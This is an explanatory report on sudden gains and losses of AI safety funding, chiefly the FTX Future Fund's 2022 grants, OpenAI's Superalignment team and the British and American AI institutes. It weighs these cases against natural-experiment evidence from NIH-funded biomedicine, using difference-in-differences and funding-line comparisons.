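# Natural Experiments in AI Safety Funding: What Followed Sudden Gains and Losses of Money

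## What makes a change in funding a natural experiment, and what are the three cases?

AI safety research is technical and policy work that aims to prevent harm from AI systems, especially systems more capable than today's. Foundations and private donors paid for most of it at first. AI companies now run their own safety teams, and governments have also contributed large sums since about 2023. Several times, one of these sources has grown or shrunk within months for reasons that had little to do with how the research was going. A funding shock is a sudden rise or fall in money or computing power (compute) that the recipients did not cause and mostly did not foresee.

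Three cases stand out. The FTX Future Fund, a foundation funded by the fortune of a cryptocurrency exchange, began making grants in February 2022 and closed that November, when the exchange went bankrupt. OpenAI promised a fifth of its compute to a new safety team in July 2023 and dissolved the team ten months later. The British and American governments set up institutes to study the risks of advanced AI, whose budgets depend on ministers and legislators.

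### Why a correlation says little

Yearly funding and the yearly number of papers have both grown, but this is weak evidence that money produces research, because donors do not give at random. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a survey of the field's funders last updated in January 2025, notes that donors often give only once they see promising projects. In that case good research attracts the money, and the correlation would appear even if the money achieved nothing. Public interest can also increase both funding and research, as when ChatGPT made AI a political subject in late 2022 and drew donors and researchers at once. An event that affects the same outcomes as a funding shock, at about the same time, is a confounder.

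The bias can also run the other way. The Nobel Prize's *Natural experiments help answer important questions* (2021), a popular account of that year's prize in economics, explains that officials probably spend more on schools where pupils do badly, so extra money can look useless even where it helps. A foundation that seeks out neglected topics creates the same bias.

In AI safety, the raw correlation between grants and papers is not even consistent across topics. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a dataset of 323 events in the field between 2005 and June 2026, compares grants with paper counts by topic. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, has about 37 times as many papers as its roughly $1 million in grants would predict, while money for governance (policy and regulation) ran ahead of publications. Part of the interpretability gap probably exists because the dataset counts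 itemised grants, and companies such as Anthropic pay for a good deal of interpretability research themselves.

### Natural experiments and difference-in-differences

To measure the effect of a funding shock, researchers need to know what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe this counterfactual. Medical researchers estimate it by choosing at random who receives a drug and comparing those patients with the ones who don't. AI safety funders don't award grants at random, so researchers have to rely on natural experiments, which are events outside their control that change conditions for some and not for others.

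Methodologists disagree about how strictly to define a natural experiment. Some reserve the term for events that assign people to groups almost at random. Craig, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Using natural experiments to evaluate population health and health system interventions*, prefer a broad definition, which also admits groups with differing degrees of exposure and covers the withdrawal of a programme as well as its start. The AI safety cases could qualify only under the broad definition, because none of them comes close to random assignment.

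In the best-known example, New Jersey raised its minimum hourly wage from $4.25 to $5.05 in the early 1990s, while neighbouring Pennsylvania left its own unchanged. The economists David Card and Alan Krueger compared employment in fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and eastern Pennsylvania. Many things change employment from year to year, but most of them would have affected both states, so the comparison helped isolate the effect of the wage increase. They found that the higher minimum wage had no effect on the number of employees, contrary to the conventional view of the time.

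Their method, difference-in-differences, compares the before-and-after change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that some research groups lose their main funder and others do not:

| | Papers in the year before | Papers in the year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that lost their funder | 40 | 36 | −4 |
| Groups with other funders | 50 | 60 | +10 |

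A simple before-and-after comparison puts the loss at 4 papers. But the groups with other funders gained 10 over the same period. If the groups that lost their funder would have gained 10 as well, they would have reached 50 papers, and the loss is 36 − 50 = −14. As a formula:

effect = (affected after − affected before) − (unaffected after − unaffected before) = (36 − 40) − (60 − 50) = −14

The estimate depends on that "if", and *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences* (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2022) sets out what it requires. The main assumption, called parallel trends, is that without the shock both groups would on average have changed by the same amount. They may start from different levels, but whatever caused that difference must not also have caused their trends to differ. If both groups would have grown by the same percentage instead of the same number of papers, the counterfactual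 is 48 and the loss is 12. The four numbers in the table are consistent with either assumption. *Identification multiplicity across study designs* (2026) treats this as a general feature of such work, because different methods rest on different assumptions about the same unobservable average and the data may not show which is correct.

The method relies on two further assumptions. The first is that nobody acted on the shock before it came. If the groups had heard rumours and stopped hiring a year early, their 40 papers would already be too low, and the method would understate the damage. The second is that the shock does not affect the comparison group. This is hard to believe in a small field, because researchers who lose a grant apply to the remaining funders and compete there with everyone else. If the unaffected groups would have published 65 papers without the extra competition, the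 real loss among the affected groups was 19. Staff who change employer distort the estimate in the opposite direction. Their papers move from one row of the table to the other, so the method overstates the loss to the field as a whole.

*COVID-19 Policy Impact Evaluation* (2020) warns that one observation before the event and one after are not enough to judge whether parallel trends are plausible. Data from several earlier years would show whether the groups had been moving together. Roth and colleagues caution that even then, the usual tests often lack the statistical power to detect a difference that matters. One remedy they describe is to assume that the trends diverge after the event by no more than they ever did before it, and to report the range of effects that this allows.

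A funding shock must meet five conditions to count as a natural experiment. Its cause must lie outside the field, so that the change was not a result of good or bad research. It needs a known date. It also needs a measurable dose, meaning the resources actually gained or lost rather than those announced. It needs a comparison group that the shock did not affect. Finally, someone must have recorded the outcomes before and after the change.

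### The three cases

| Case | Date | Source of the shock | Announced amount | Resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTX Future Fund | Opened February 2022; FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022 | Wealth and failure of a cryptocurrency exchange | About $32 million in AI safety grants, February to August 2022 (estimate) | Money |
| OpenAI's Superalignment team | Pledge in July 2023; end of the team in May 2024 | Decisions of the company's management | 20% of compute, over four years | Compute |
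| British and American institutes | British announcement on 24 April 2023; new names for both institutes in 2025 | Government budgets and changes of policy | Britain: £100 million at the start. United States: part of the yearly budget of a standards agency, NIST | Public money |

The FTX collapse comes closest to meeting all five conditions. The exchange failed for reasons unrelated to how alignment research was going, the date is exact, and an archived list of grants gives at least a rough measure of the size of the funding change. Projects funded by others could serve as a comparison group, but the two groups overlap. Redwood Research, a nonprofit laboratory, received $6.6 million from FTX in July 2022 and $10.7 million from Open Philanthropy, the field's largest donor, in the same year. ChatGPT also appeared in the same month as the bankruptcy, so any comparison of the whole field before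 and after November 2022 mixes their effects. The fund's rise is weaker evidence than its fall because its backers chose AI safety deliberately and it seems to have accepted only about 4% of applications, which makes its grantees a hand-picked group.

Another limit is that a natural experiment reveals the effect only among those whose behaviour it changed, a result for which Joshua Angrist and Guido Imbens shared the 2021 prize. We can't learn the value of FTX's money from a project that another donor would have paid for anyway. A study of this case therefore also has to measure substitution, in which other funders or employers take on the work that a lost funder had paid for.

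Superalignment, the OpenAI team, worked on how to control AI systems much more capable than people. The pledge and the end of the team both have dates, but the other conditions look doubtful. The cause lay inside the organisation, and the company dissolved the team after its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left, so the loss of compute is hard to separate from the loss of the people who directed it. OpenAI promised a percentage of its compute rather than a fixed amount, so the dose is hard to establish from outside. Only one team was affected, whereas standard methods of calculating uncertainty assume many affected and many unaffected units. Roth and colleagues note that these methods can perform poorly when few units are affected. Qualitative evidence may be better for a case like this. Craig and colleagues recommend using interviews and documents to work out why a change did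 or did not have an effect, and departing employees have provided some of both.

The dates and amounts of funding are clearer for the two institutes, since governments publish budgets. It is less clear whether the cause lies outside the field. Ministers funded AI safety in 2023 because AI had become a public concern, and the same concern was drawing researchers into the field independently of that funding. A new institute also has no earlier output to compare against, so only a comparison at the level of the field can show whether it added work or moved it from elsewhere. Comparing Britain with the United States is similar to comparing New Jersey with Pennsylvania, but both countries founded institutes in 2023, and what one does can influence the other. *Identification multiplicity across study designs* points out that a neighbour may share a policy's spillovers, and being close by does not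 make its trend parallel.

### Announced, committed, paid and spent

A funder announces a sum in a press release, commits it to named recipients, and then pays it out. The recipients spend it on salaries and equipment for research. Some of the money can be late or disappear at any stage.

An early example shows how far apart the stages can be. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit, awarded the field's first large round of research grants. The Center for Effective Altruism's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) tried to count money when the work took place rather than when the grant was announced. It assumed that the grantees spent none of the money in 2015, 37% in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later. University administration alone delayed the money for months. Anyone who dated the shock to 2015 and looked for papers that year would have wrongly concluded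 that the grants had no effect.

Multi-year grants cause the opposite problem, making funding appear to spike in the year of the award and then fall. In 2021, for example, Open Philanthropy gave a Berkeley research centre $11 million to last five years. Large gifts can stay unspent for even longer. FLI received cryptocurrency worth $665 million in 2021, and a reader of *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* guessed that this might mean $30 million of spending in 2024. A later tally from FLI's grant programmes came to about $5 million, though that figure is also uncertain. FTX's bankruptcy also exposed recipients to clawback, in which a bankruptcy estate demands the return of money paid before the failure. The survey's estimate of $32 million therefore leaves out everything after 1 August 2022, and it may still be too high if some of the earlier grants were never paid in full.

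Late reporting can create the appearance of a funding shock that never happened. *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* adds up grants from effective altruism, the philanthropic movement behind much of the field's early money, and at first reported a steady decline since the fall of FTX. Its compiler withdrew that conclusion after readers supplied missing funders and grants not yet in the public databases. The databases have improved, but they are still not exact records. *Announcing Trace* presents a database that covers $2.8 billion of AI safety funding going back to 2003 and uses rough estimates, marked as such, for sums that funders do not report.

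### Output, hiring and direction

Output means papers, software tools and evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or is inclined to do. Papers are the easiest of these to count and also to misread. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* counts 25 papers in 2021 on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training models on people's judgements of their answers, and 1,777 in 2025. Most of the growth came from the technique becoming a standard part of building commercial models, not from a boom in safety research.

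Hiring covers moves between employers as well as headcount, which is measured where possible in full-time equivalents (two half-time workers count as one). Moves need separate attention because they can raise spending without more work getting done. In 2016 several leading researchers left nonprofits and universities for Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The Center for Effective Altruism estimated that such a move could raise a researcher's recorded cost roughly tenfold, while output might change much less.

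Direction is the share of work that goes to each topic. Shares are better than raw counts here because nearly every topic grows in a growing field. Economists have studied how funding affects direction before. *Incentives and Creativity* compares biologists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with similarly accomplished scientists on ordinary government grants. It examines whether the Hughes funding led its recipients into new lines of inquiry, as well as how many influential papers they wrote. In AI safety, topic labels are less reliable. Manifund's *Trace* database relies mostly on AI to sort grants by cause and carries a warning that the tags may be wrong. The paper counts in *A Genealogy of AI Safety* depend on search terms, and its compiler had to drop "interpretability" as a standalone term because it matched almost all of general machine learning.

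### How much money there was before 2024

AI safety spending was tiny by the standards of most sciences. A Center for Effective Altruism study put it at $1.75 million in 2014, $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016. The usual figure for 2017 is about $9 million, which *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* attributes to the same study. But the study gave $10.5 million, a forecast from February 2017 that it called "a very loose guess". In March 2017, Open Philanthropy made a $30 million grant to OpenAI, which raised its awards for technical safety that year to $43.2 million. The total for 2017 is therefore about $10 million or more than $40 million, depending on whether one counts work done or grants awarded, and on whether one includes general support for OpenAI.

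By 2019 the annual figure was roughly $40 million. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund gave an estimated $32 million in half a year, a large sum in a field where the main funders' combined giving had grown by about $13 million a year on average. In 2023 Open Philanthropy spent about $46 million, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (which mainly distributes the money of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype) about $30 million, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants, about $4.3 million, for a total of about $80 million. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* gives a much larger total, about $242 million in itemised grants for 2022 and 2023 together, but it includes government programmes as well as philanthropy.

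The three funders' $80 million leaves out smaller funds, most individual donors, university research and everything that AI companies spend on their own safety teams. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimates about $11 million for academic research in 2023, nearly all of it from one American government programme, and about $32 million a year for four companies, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. The company figure is based on guessed team sizes multiplied by twice the typical salary. It is probably too low, because the multiplier comes from nonprofits' accounts and companies are likely to spend far more on compute than those nonprofits do. None of the grant totals include compute that a company gives its own researchers, as OpenAI promised to do in 2023.

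## What have sudden funding changes done in other sciences?

The best evidence comes from American biomedicine. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, spends $30 billion to $40 billion a year, most of it on grants. Its standard grant, the R01, lasts four or five years and supports a laboratory led by one senior scientist. The NIH keeps records of applications, reviewers' scores and payments, so economists can compare large numbers of laboratories that gained or lost money with similar ones that did not.

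### Applicants near the funding line

NIH reviewers score each application, and the agency mostly funds the best scores until the money runs out. An applicant just above the funding line is probably about as able as one just below it, so a gap in their later output is mostly the effect of the grant. Economists call this design regression discontinuity. The line isn't perfectly strict, because officials sometimes fund an application below it or pass over one above it. Researchers correct for this by dividing the jump in output at the line by the jump in the chance of funding:

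effect of a grant = (output just above − output just below) / (chance of funding just above − chance of funding just below)

If applicants just above the line published 0.6 more papers than those just below it and were 60 percentage points more likely to get the money (invented numbers), the effect of a grant would be 0.6 / 0.6 = 1 extra paper.

Jacob and Lefgren (2011), in *The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity*, studied successful and unsuccessful R01 applications from 1980 to 2000. They found that a grant of roughly $1.7 million led to only one additional publication over the next five years, a 7% increase. This implies that the scientists would have published about 14 papers without the grant.

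Rejected applicants look for money elsewhere, and some find it, so the result does not mean that a biomedical paper costs $1.7 million. If they raise $1.3 million from other sources, the comparison measures the effect of only the remaining $400,000, and the one extra paper cost $400,000. Jacob and Lefgren regard their result as consistent with a competitive market for research funding, in which a scientist who loses an NIH grant moves to another funder. This substitution makes the measured effect smaller than the effect of the money. It also hides the loss to whoever would otherwise have received the other funders' $1.3 million.

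Studying whole areas of research instead of single applicants avoids part of this problem. NIH procedure makes this possible, as Myers (2020) explains in the online appendix to *The Elasticity of Science*. Reviewers judge applications in groups defined by scientific topic, but the applications compete for money by disease, within the budgets of separate institutes such as the National Cancer Institute. One application can therefore be funded while another with equally good reviews is not, because its institute had more to spend that year. Azoulay, Graff Zivin, Li and Sampat used rigid review rules like these as a natural experiment and found that an extra $10 million of NIH funding led to a net increase of 2.7 patents by drug and biotechnology companies.

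### How much of the money goes into pay

Extra money buys more research only if more of researchers' time is available. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, starts from the fact that most research spending goes to salaries. The supply of scientists and engineers is inelastic, meaning it responds little to pay, and training new ones takes years. When a government suddenly spends more, employers therefore bid against each other for roughly the same people.

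Using wage data from a large American household survey, Goolsbee found that government research spending raised scientists' wages significantly, especially for physicists and aeronautical engineers, whose work is close to defence. Estimates that leave out this wage increase may overstate the effect of research policy by 30 to 50%, so spending that seems to buy 100 units of additional research may buy only 67 to 77.

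Companies that receive no government money also have to pay the higher wages, so they do less research and would make a misleading comparison group.

### The doubling of the NIH budget

The NIH's budget doubled between 1998 and 2003, growing about 15% a year. In *Be Careful What You Wish For*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, the economists Richard Freeman and John Van Reenen saw no dramatic outpouring of high-quality research and concluded that the doubling had worsened some existing problems, especially for younger researchers. Medical schools had expanded and hired many young scientists on salaries that depended on grants. Once the budget stopped growing, a larger pool of applicants competed for a limited number of awards.

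New awards can fall sharply when a budget merely stops growing. Suppose an agency supports 100 four-year grants, of which 25 end each year and are replaced by 25 new ones. If its budget grows by 15%, it can support 115 grants, so that year it makes 40 new awards instead of 25, an increase of 60%. If the budget then stays flat, it can make only 25 new awards the next year, a fall of almost 40%, while the people hired during the growth are now applying as well.

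The doubling is fairly weak evidence about output. It reached all of American biomedicine, which leaves no obvious comparison group, and "no dramatic outpouring" is a judgement about what one might have expected for the money. The doubling is better evidence about the squeeze, because the mechanism is mostly arithmetic and would work the same way in any field that pays salaries out of multi-year grants.

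### When the money comes late

A late grant can do harm even when it is paid in full. In *Science, interrupted*, Tham (2023) used payment records from a group of American universities to compare laboratories whose R01 grants the NIH renewed on time with laboratories that waited more than 30 days. All the laboratories got their renewals, so none had lost its money because reviewers thought its work was poor.

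Laboratories whose only R01 was interrupted spent 52% less than uninterrupted ones over the 16 months from three months before the old grant expired to a year after. At the lowest point they spent 96% less, and they took about nine months after the expiry to catch up. Most of the fall was in payments to employees. Laboratories with several R01s kept their total spending stable because they could draw on their other grants.

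Tham also looked for an effect on publications, but the estimates were too imprecise to tell whether there was one, even though the disruption had halved laboratories' spending for more than a year. The NIH may renew the strongest projects first, which would bias the comparison, although interrupted laboratories had not been on a less productive path beforehand.

The effect on careers was much easier to see. In *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024) linked the same kind of interruption to American tax and census records. In laboratories with one R01, a gap of more than 30 days raised the probability that a worker had no job in the United States by 3 percentage points, an increase of almost 40%. The effect lasted at least five years. The rise was 6.1 points among graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, while faculty employment showed no effect.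 About half of those pushed out of American jobs seem to have left the country, and most published less afterwards. Those who kept working in the United States earned 20% less than colleagues whose funding had continued.

Funding gaps of more than 90 days did no more damage than shorter ones, which suggests that universities could not bridge even a short gap. In laboratories with several R01s, the effect on jobs and earnings was zero, with little statistical uncertainty. This makes the main finding more believable, because a confounder such as a bad year for biomedical hiring would probably have affected these laboratories too. Tham and colleagues also interviewed six senior scientists, one of whom described a technician who had left for a new job before the laboratory secured its money.

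Grant delays are a current problem at the NIH. Powers Health's *Drop in NIH Funding Delays Thousands of Studies* (2026) reports that one of the agency's institutes warned it might leave up to $500 million unused because it had too few staff to process grants. A government spokesperson replied that timelines had returned to normal and that the NIH intended to commit all the money Congress had provided. Michael Lauer, who formerly led the agency's external grantmaking, said that scientists were rewriting applications instead of doing research.

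### When a whole field loses money

A late renewal affects one laboratory at a time. In *Cutting the Innovation Engine*, Babina, He and colleagues (2023) studied cuts to entire fields, which is closer to what happens when a major donor fails. They found 61 narrow fields in which federal money fell by at least 40% in a single year and later recovered, with no large swing in the two years before the cut. Temporary cuts like these are more likely to come from politics than from a lack of good ideas. For example, agencies sometimes cut programmes because Congress had earmarked money for something unrelated.

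The comparison covers about 18,000 people at 22 universities between 2001 and 2017. Some 1,300 of them had depended on one of the fields that lost money, and the other 16,700 worked in fields that never had such a cut. The main results for the affected researchers were:

| Outcome | Change after the cut |
|---|---|
| Own federal funding | −28% |
| Private funding, in fields that receive any | +29% |
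| Total funding | −14% |
| Publications | −15% |
| Chance of working at a university | about −30%, relative to the average |
| Wages | No significant change |

Funding for the fields recovered in less than three years, but the affected researchers' own federal funding stayed low. Some of them needed a new grant when none was available, and in the meantime students moved to other projects and teams looked for other sponsors. Researchers who had recently won an award avoided most of the harm.

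Private money replaced part of the lost funding and changed what researchers produced. They published fewer papers, and the missing ones were mostly basic research that would have been cited more than average. A researcher's chance of being named on a patent roughly doubled, but the extra patents were of lower quality and more often belonged to companies. Babina and colleagues attribute this mainly to contracts, since companies that sponsor university research usually claim rights over the results and federal agencies usually do not. Replacing federal money with private money can therefore keep a researcher employed and still reduce the amount of open research.

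The 15% fall in publications is less certain than the other results. The published standard error implies a 95% range of roughly 4% to 27%. The fall seems to begin only in the second or third year, and Babina and colleagues advise caution because the yearly estimates are noisy. The count covers only biomedical journals.

Still, a 15% loss of papers from a 14% loss of funding is a much stronger response than Jacob and Lefgren's single extra paper for $1.7 million. The scale of the shock probably explains some of the difference. A rejected applicant can turn to other funders whose budgets are unchanged, but when a whole field loses money, all its researchers turn to the same few alternatives at once. Babina and colleagues also found that sudden increases in a field's funding had effects of similar size in the opposite direction, though with more noise. That is some reason not to treat the NIH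 doubling as proof that extra money achieves little.

Azoulay and three colleagues (2025) studied a hypothetical cut to NIH funding. In Clancy's *What if the NIH had been 40% smaller?*, one of them explains that they identified the 40% of NIH grants made between 1980 and 2007 that had the worst review scores. Removing these grants amounts to raising the funding bar, the lowest expected value per dollar at which a funder will still make a grant. They then traced drug patents back to the research behind them. The Good Science Project's *What if NIH Had Been 40% Smaller?* (2025) describes the sample as 557 drugs approved between 2000 and 2023. More than half of the drugs were connected to work that the cut would probably have eliminated, according to MIT's *How federal research support has helped create life-changing medicines*.

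The study shows that grants near the bottom of the ranking were often linked to useful drugs, so a funder that cuts from the bottom cannot assume it is losing only worthless projects. It doesn't show that half the drugs would be missing without those grants, because a patent can cite many papers, one link is enough to count, and another funder might have paid for the work.

### The price of changing direction

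Funders often want different research as well as more of it. The NIH sometimes invites applications on a chosen topic, and Myers used these invitations to measure how much money it takes to draw scientists away from their usual topics. He found that even a small move cost a lot. An earlier version of the paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), estimated that moving a scientist by one standard deviation, which Myers considered a small difference in practice, required four times the funds, or an extra $1 million a year. If that $1 million is the whole increase, the ordinary level was about $330,000 a year.

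Such programmes can still be worth their high price. In the 2018 version, Myers judged the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research to be quite similar. The published version is more favourable to directed research, because scientists who pursued the targeted grants appeared to be more productive, perhaps enough to outweigh the extra cost.

Giving scientists more freedom may be another way to change the direction of research. The Howard Hughes programme gives biologists longer funding and more control over what they study, and Tham notes that its scientists were more likely than comparable ones to explore new directions and to write high-impact papers. However, a funder that offers this freedom cannot choose what the scientists study.

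### What to expect in AI safety

If AI safety behaved like biomedicine, these studies would lead to the following predictions.

| Outcome | Prediction | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Losing a funder cuts total funding by less than that funder's share, and output falls roughly in line with the total | Babina and colleagues |
| Delay | Spending and jobs change within months, papers after two or three years | Tham; Babina and colleagues |
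| Pay | A sudden gain partly turns into higher salaries, but a loss does not clearly lower them | Goolsbee; Babina and colleagues |
| Career exits | Junior people with a single source of funding leave first, and many do not return | Tham and colleagues |
| Topic | Established researchers move only for far more money than their current topic offers | Myers |

Probably not all of these carry over to AI safety. The delay is probably shorter, since AI researchers usually post papers online without waiting for a journal. Substitution could also work differently. A biologist can apply to many funders, but in AI safety, replacing a lost grant may depend on Open Philanthropy's decision alone, so anywhere from all to none of the money could be replaced.

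The job market is also different. The faculty in the NIH studies were protected by permanent posts, which few people at AI safety nonprofits have, so one would expect more of them to leave. But many can move to an AI company, often for higher pay, and some continue to do safety research there, so average earnings could rise after a loss of funding. The Babina result on patents suggests checking instead whether researchers who move still publish what they find.

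Myers's estimate of what it costs to get scientists to change topic applies to established scientists with laboratories and reputations to protect. A young field grows largely through newcomers who have not yet chosen a topic, and steering them should cost less. The supply of AI safety researchers may also be more elastic than the supply of physicists Goolsbee studied, because the field can recruit from the much larger machine learning workforce. But it has to compete with AI companies for those recruits, which affects its absorptive capacity, meaning how much extra money it can turn into useful work within a given time.

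Finally, a field with a few hundred workers offers very little data. Even with 1,300 affected people, Babina and colleagues could only estimate that publications fell by somewhere between 4% and 27%. With a tenth as many people and everything else equal, the margin of error would be about three times as wide, so an estimated fall of 15% could mean anything from a loss of half the papers to a gain of a fifth. An effect as large as the one in biomedicine could therefore go undetected in AI safety paper counts, and individual grants and careers are likely to be more informative.

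## What did the FTX Future Fund add to AI safety in 2022?

Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, set up the Future Fund to improve humanity's long-term prospects, and AI was one of about ten areas it supported. *Announcing the Future Fund* gave a target of at least $100 million for 2022, and possibly up to $1 billion. The fund promised AI safety about a third of the $100 million.

### How much money went to AI safety

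By mid-June the FTX Future Fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. Of these, 76 (29%) were for AI, worth about $20 million (15% of the money). The fund gave more to biological risks and recovery from catastrophe ($30 million) and to effective altruism projects ($34 million). Some awards outside the AI category also helped the field, such as $2 million to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers post their work.

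The total grew over the summer, reaching $160 million by 1 September according to Fortune (2022). ChainCatcher's *The FTX charity fund Future Fund has committed over $210 million* (2022), an item on a cryptocurrency news site, treated the $160 million as the staff's share and added more than $50 million from regrantors, the outside individuals to whom the fund gave budgets. The lower total looks more likely, because the June figure already included regrants and the fund then expected to make about $25 million of further grants soon, which would have brought the total to $157 million.

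*An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* gives the best figure for AI safety alone, an estimate of $32 million based on the fund's grants database. The estimate covers grants up to 1 August and is $12 million higher than the June figure. If it includes the $6.6 million that Redwood Research received from FTX in July, that one laboratory accounts for more than half of the increase.

The estimate may be too high, both because FTX may never have paid some grants in full and because some entries in the database were maximum amounts. For example, the fund offered up to $490,000 for ML Safety Scholars, a summer course for up to 100 students. Stipends of up to $4,500 each would have cost $450,000 if 100 students had graduated, but only 63 did, and their stipends cost at most $284,000. The course also had to pay teaching assistants and may have paid dropouts for part of the summer, but it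 probably did not need the full $490,000.

*Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI* (2022), a summary of New York Times reporting, gives a similar figure of $30 million earmarked for AI safety. This is only weak confirmation, since both totals may come from the same public list.

The Times also reported that FTX had given or promised more than $530 million to AI organisations of all kinds. About $500 million of that was an investment in Anthropic. Bankman-Fried led Anthropic's $580 million funding round (Kahn, 2022, *Why Sam Bankman-Fried’s FTX debacle is roiling A.I. research*). Counting the investment as a grant would make the funding shock look more than fifteen times as large. But FTX received shares in return, and other investors might have bought them instead. Anthropic was building powerful models as well as studying how to make them safe, so only part of the money can have paid for safety research.

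### Three ways of giving the money away

The fund treated 2022 as a test of different ways to make grants. Its open call began on 28 February and gave anyone three weeks to apply. The fund received more than 1,700 applications and accepted 69. Staff decided most cases within about two weeks but spent much of their time debating borderline ones. They judged that their other activities produced more than twice as much value per hour.

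Regranting was meant to find projects that a large funder would miss. According to the FTX Future Fund's *Announcing the Future Fund's Regranting Program*, the first group had 21 members. By April the program had more than 100 regrantors, with budgets from $100,000 to a few million dollars each, and the fund had set aside over $100 million for a six-month trial. Staff checked each recommendation for possible harm and conflicts of interest, usually within 72 hours. The fund paid regrantors for the volume and quality of their grants, and part of the payment depended on whether it later supported the same projects. More than half of the regrantors had made no grants by June.

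Staff also made 25 awards to projects they had found themselves, and these were much larger on average. The largest named awards were $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, which makes its own grants, and about $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism.

| Channel | All awards | All money | AI awards | AI money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open call | 69 | about $26 million | 15 | $5 million |
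| Regranting | 168 | about $31 million | 60 | $11 million |
| Staff-led | 25 | about $73 million | 1 | $5 million |
| Total | 262 | about $132 million | 76 | $20 million |

The amounts do not add up exactly because the fund rounded them.

Regranting supplied more than half of the AI money, although it made up less than a quarter of the fund's total. Nearly half of the regranted AI money went to the laboratory Ought in a single $5 million award. The other 59 awards totaled about $6 million, an average of roughly $100,000, and many supported one person. Andi Peng, for instance, received $42,600 for salary and compute for alignment research. More than 20 students received between $3,000 and $20,000 for summer research and study, mainly in AI safety. If grants like these led to research careers, most of the resulting papers would have appeared years after the fund closed.

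### The randomised part of the programme

The regranting programme contained a small randomised experiment. Besides the regrantors, the FTX Future Fund recruited more than 50 "grant recommenders", who could propose grants on a short form but had no budgets. It wanted to try several versions of the programme and partly randomised who took part in each. Staff thought the randomisation also helped to avoid quarrels about who had been selected.

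The experiment could have tested whether people with their own budgets find more or better projects than people who can only make suggestions. A fair test would average over everyone assigned to each group, including those who made no grants. Excluding inactive members would limit the comparison to the keenest people in each group, and having a budget may affect who stays active.

The experiment would have been a weak test even with complete records. Eleven regrants of at least $500,000 made up $23 million of the $31 million, so one or two large awards could have decided the result. A recommender could also have passed an idea to a friend with a budget. The experiment could not show what AI safety gained from the money, because the fund randomised who chose the grants, not which projects received them.

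A reader of the June update suggested getting more out of the programme by borrowing a method from economics. Researchers estimate the effect of a sentence by using the random assignment of court cases to stricter and more lenient judges. One could similarly compare projects backed by generous and cautious regrantors. But regrantors looked for their own projects rather than being assigned them at random, so a generous regrantor's projects may have differed from a cautious one's before any money arrived.

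The same reader proposed comparing open-call applicants just above and just below the funding line, as economists have done with the NIH. First reviewers scored the applications out of 10. About 20% of applications scored 6 or more, and the fund accepted 18% of those. Its other published percentages imply that an application scoring between 4 and 6 had only about a 1% chance of acceptance. The scores therefore helped predict which applications were funded, but the fund rejected most of the high scorers after further discussion, so there was no clear line at 6. With only 15 AI awards from the open call, the comparison would also have been very imprecise for AI safety. The reader's simplest suggestion was to approve some grants at random, which would have given the clearest evidence.

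The June update compared the three channels but gave no results for the randomised groups. The fund planned a more systematic review of regranting once the trial ended in October. Kahn reported that the fund's directors and advisers all resigned in November.

### How much would have happened anyway?

The fund's staff had expected that the best staff-led projects "would largely get funded anyway", and their experience in the first months was consistent with this. Nick Beckstead, who ran the fund, had made grants at Open Philanthropy and would have known many of the same projects.

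The other two channels turned up more new projects. Staff thought they would not otherwise have known about most of the regrants, but estimated that they would probably have been happy to make about 80% of the regrants, by value, on their own judgement. This suggests that regranting changed what the fund supported mainly by finding projects, and much less by lowering its standards.

The open call was more disappointing. The fund had hoped to attract founders from outside its usual circles, but most of the promising applications came from effective altruists or people already working in its areas of interest. The three-week application window may have been too short. One commenter doubted that outsiders with full-time jobs could develop a good proposal in that time, and another had heard of the fund only in mid-April, after the call had closed.

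A project that was new to the Future Fund could still have found money elsewhere. The Long-Term Future Fund was already making small grants to people moving into AI safety, and one commenter encouraged such people to apply there. Some of the smallest regrants may therefore have replaced money that the Long-Term Future Fund would have given. The staff who ran the regranting programme made the judgements about what was new, and they did so before most projects had produced anything.

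If another donor would have paid for the one staff-led AI project, worth $5 million, and nobody else would have paid for the others, about $16 million of the $21 million in the rounded June figures, or three quarters, was additional for the recipients. This is a rough upper limit, because every other project with a willing donor lowers the share. The gain to the field could be larger than the gain to the recipients, since a donor who no longer had to pay for the $5 million project could support different safety work.

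### What individual grants produced

Ought used its $5 million to build Elicit, a research assistant that uses language models to find papers and extract information from them. The safety argument was that people can supervise an AI system better if they can check the steps of its work as well as the final answer. The grant was larger than the combined funding Ought had received from the other funders listed on the EA Forum's reference page *Ought*, which were Open Philanthropy (just over $3.1 million), the Survival and Flourishing Fund (nearly $800,000) and Effective Altruism Funds ($60,000).

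In September 2023 Ought (2023) announced that it had turned Elicit into a separate company and that most of Ought's staff had moved there. Elicit raised $9 million from investors and reported more than 200,000 monthly users. Ought kept a stake in the company but expected to do very little for the next few years. The FTX money helped to build a widely used product, but the number of users is weak evidence of whether it made AI safer. It is also uncertain how much credit the grant deserves, because Open Philanthropy had supported Ought before and might have paid for more of the work if FTX had not.

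Lionel Levine, a mathematics professor at Cornell, received $1.5 million through the open call to work on alignment theory with students and collaborators. The fund's staff singled this out as an AI project they might not otherwise have considered. It is probably the best example of the fund influencing what people researched. Myers found that it takes a lot of money to move established biomedical scientists to new topics, but Levine had applied for this grant and was presumably interested already. The grant's effect on output is harder to isolate because it supported several people, and other grants could also have funded their papers.

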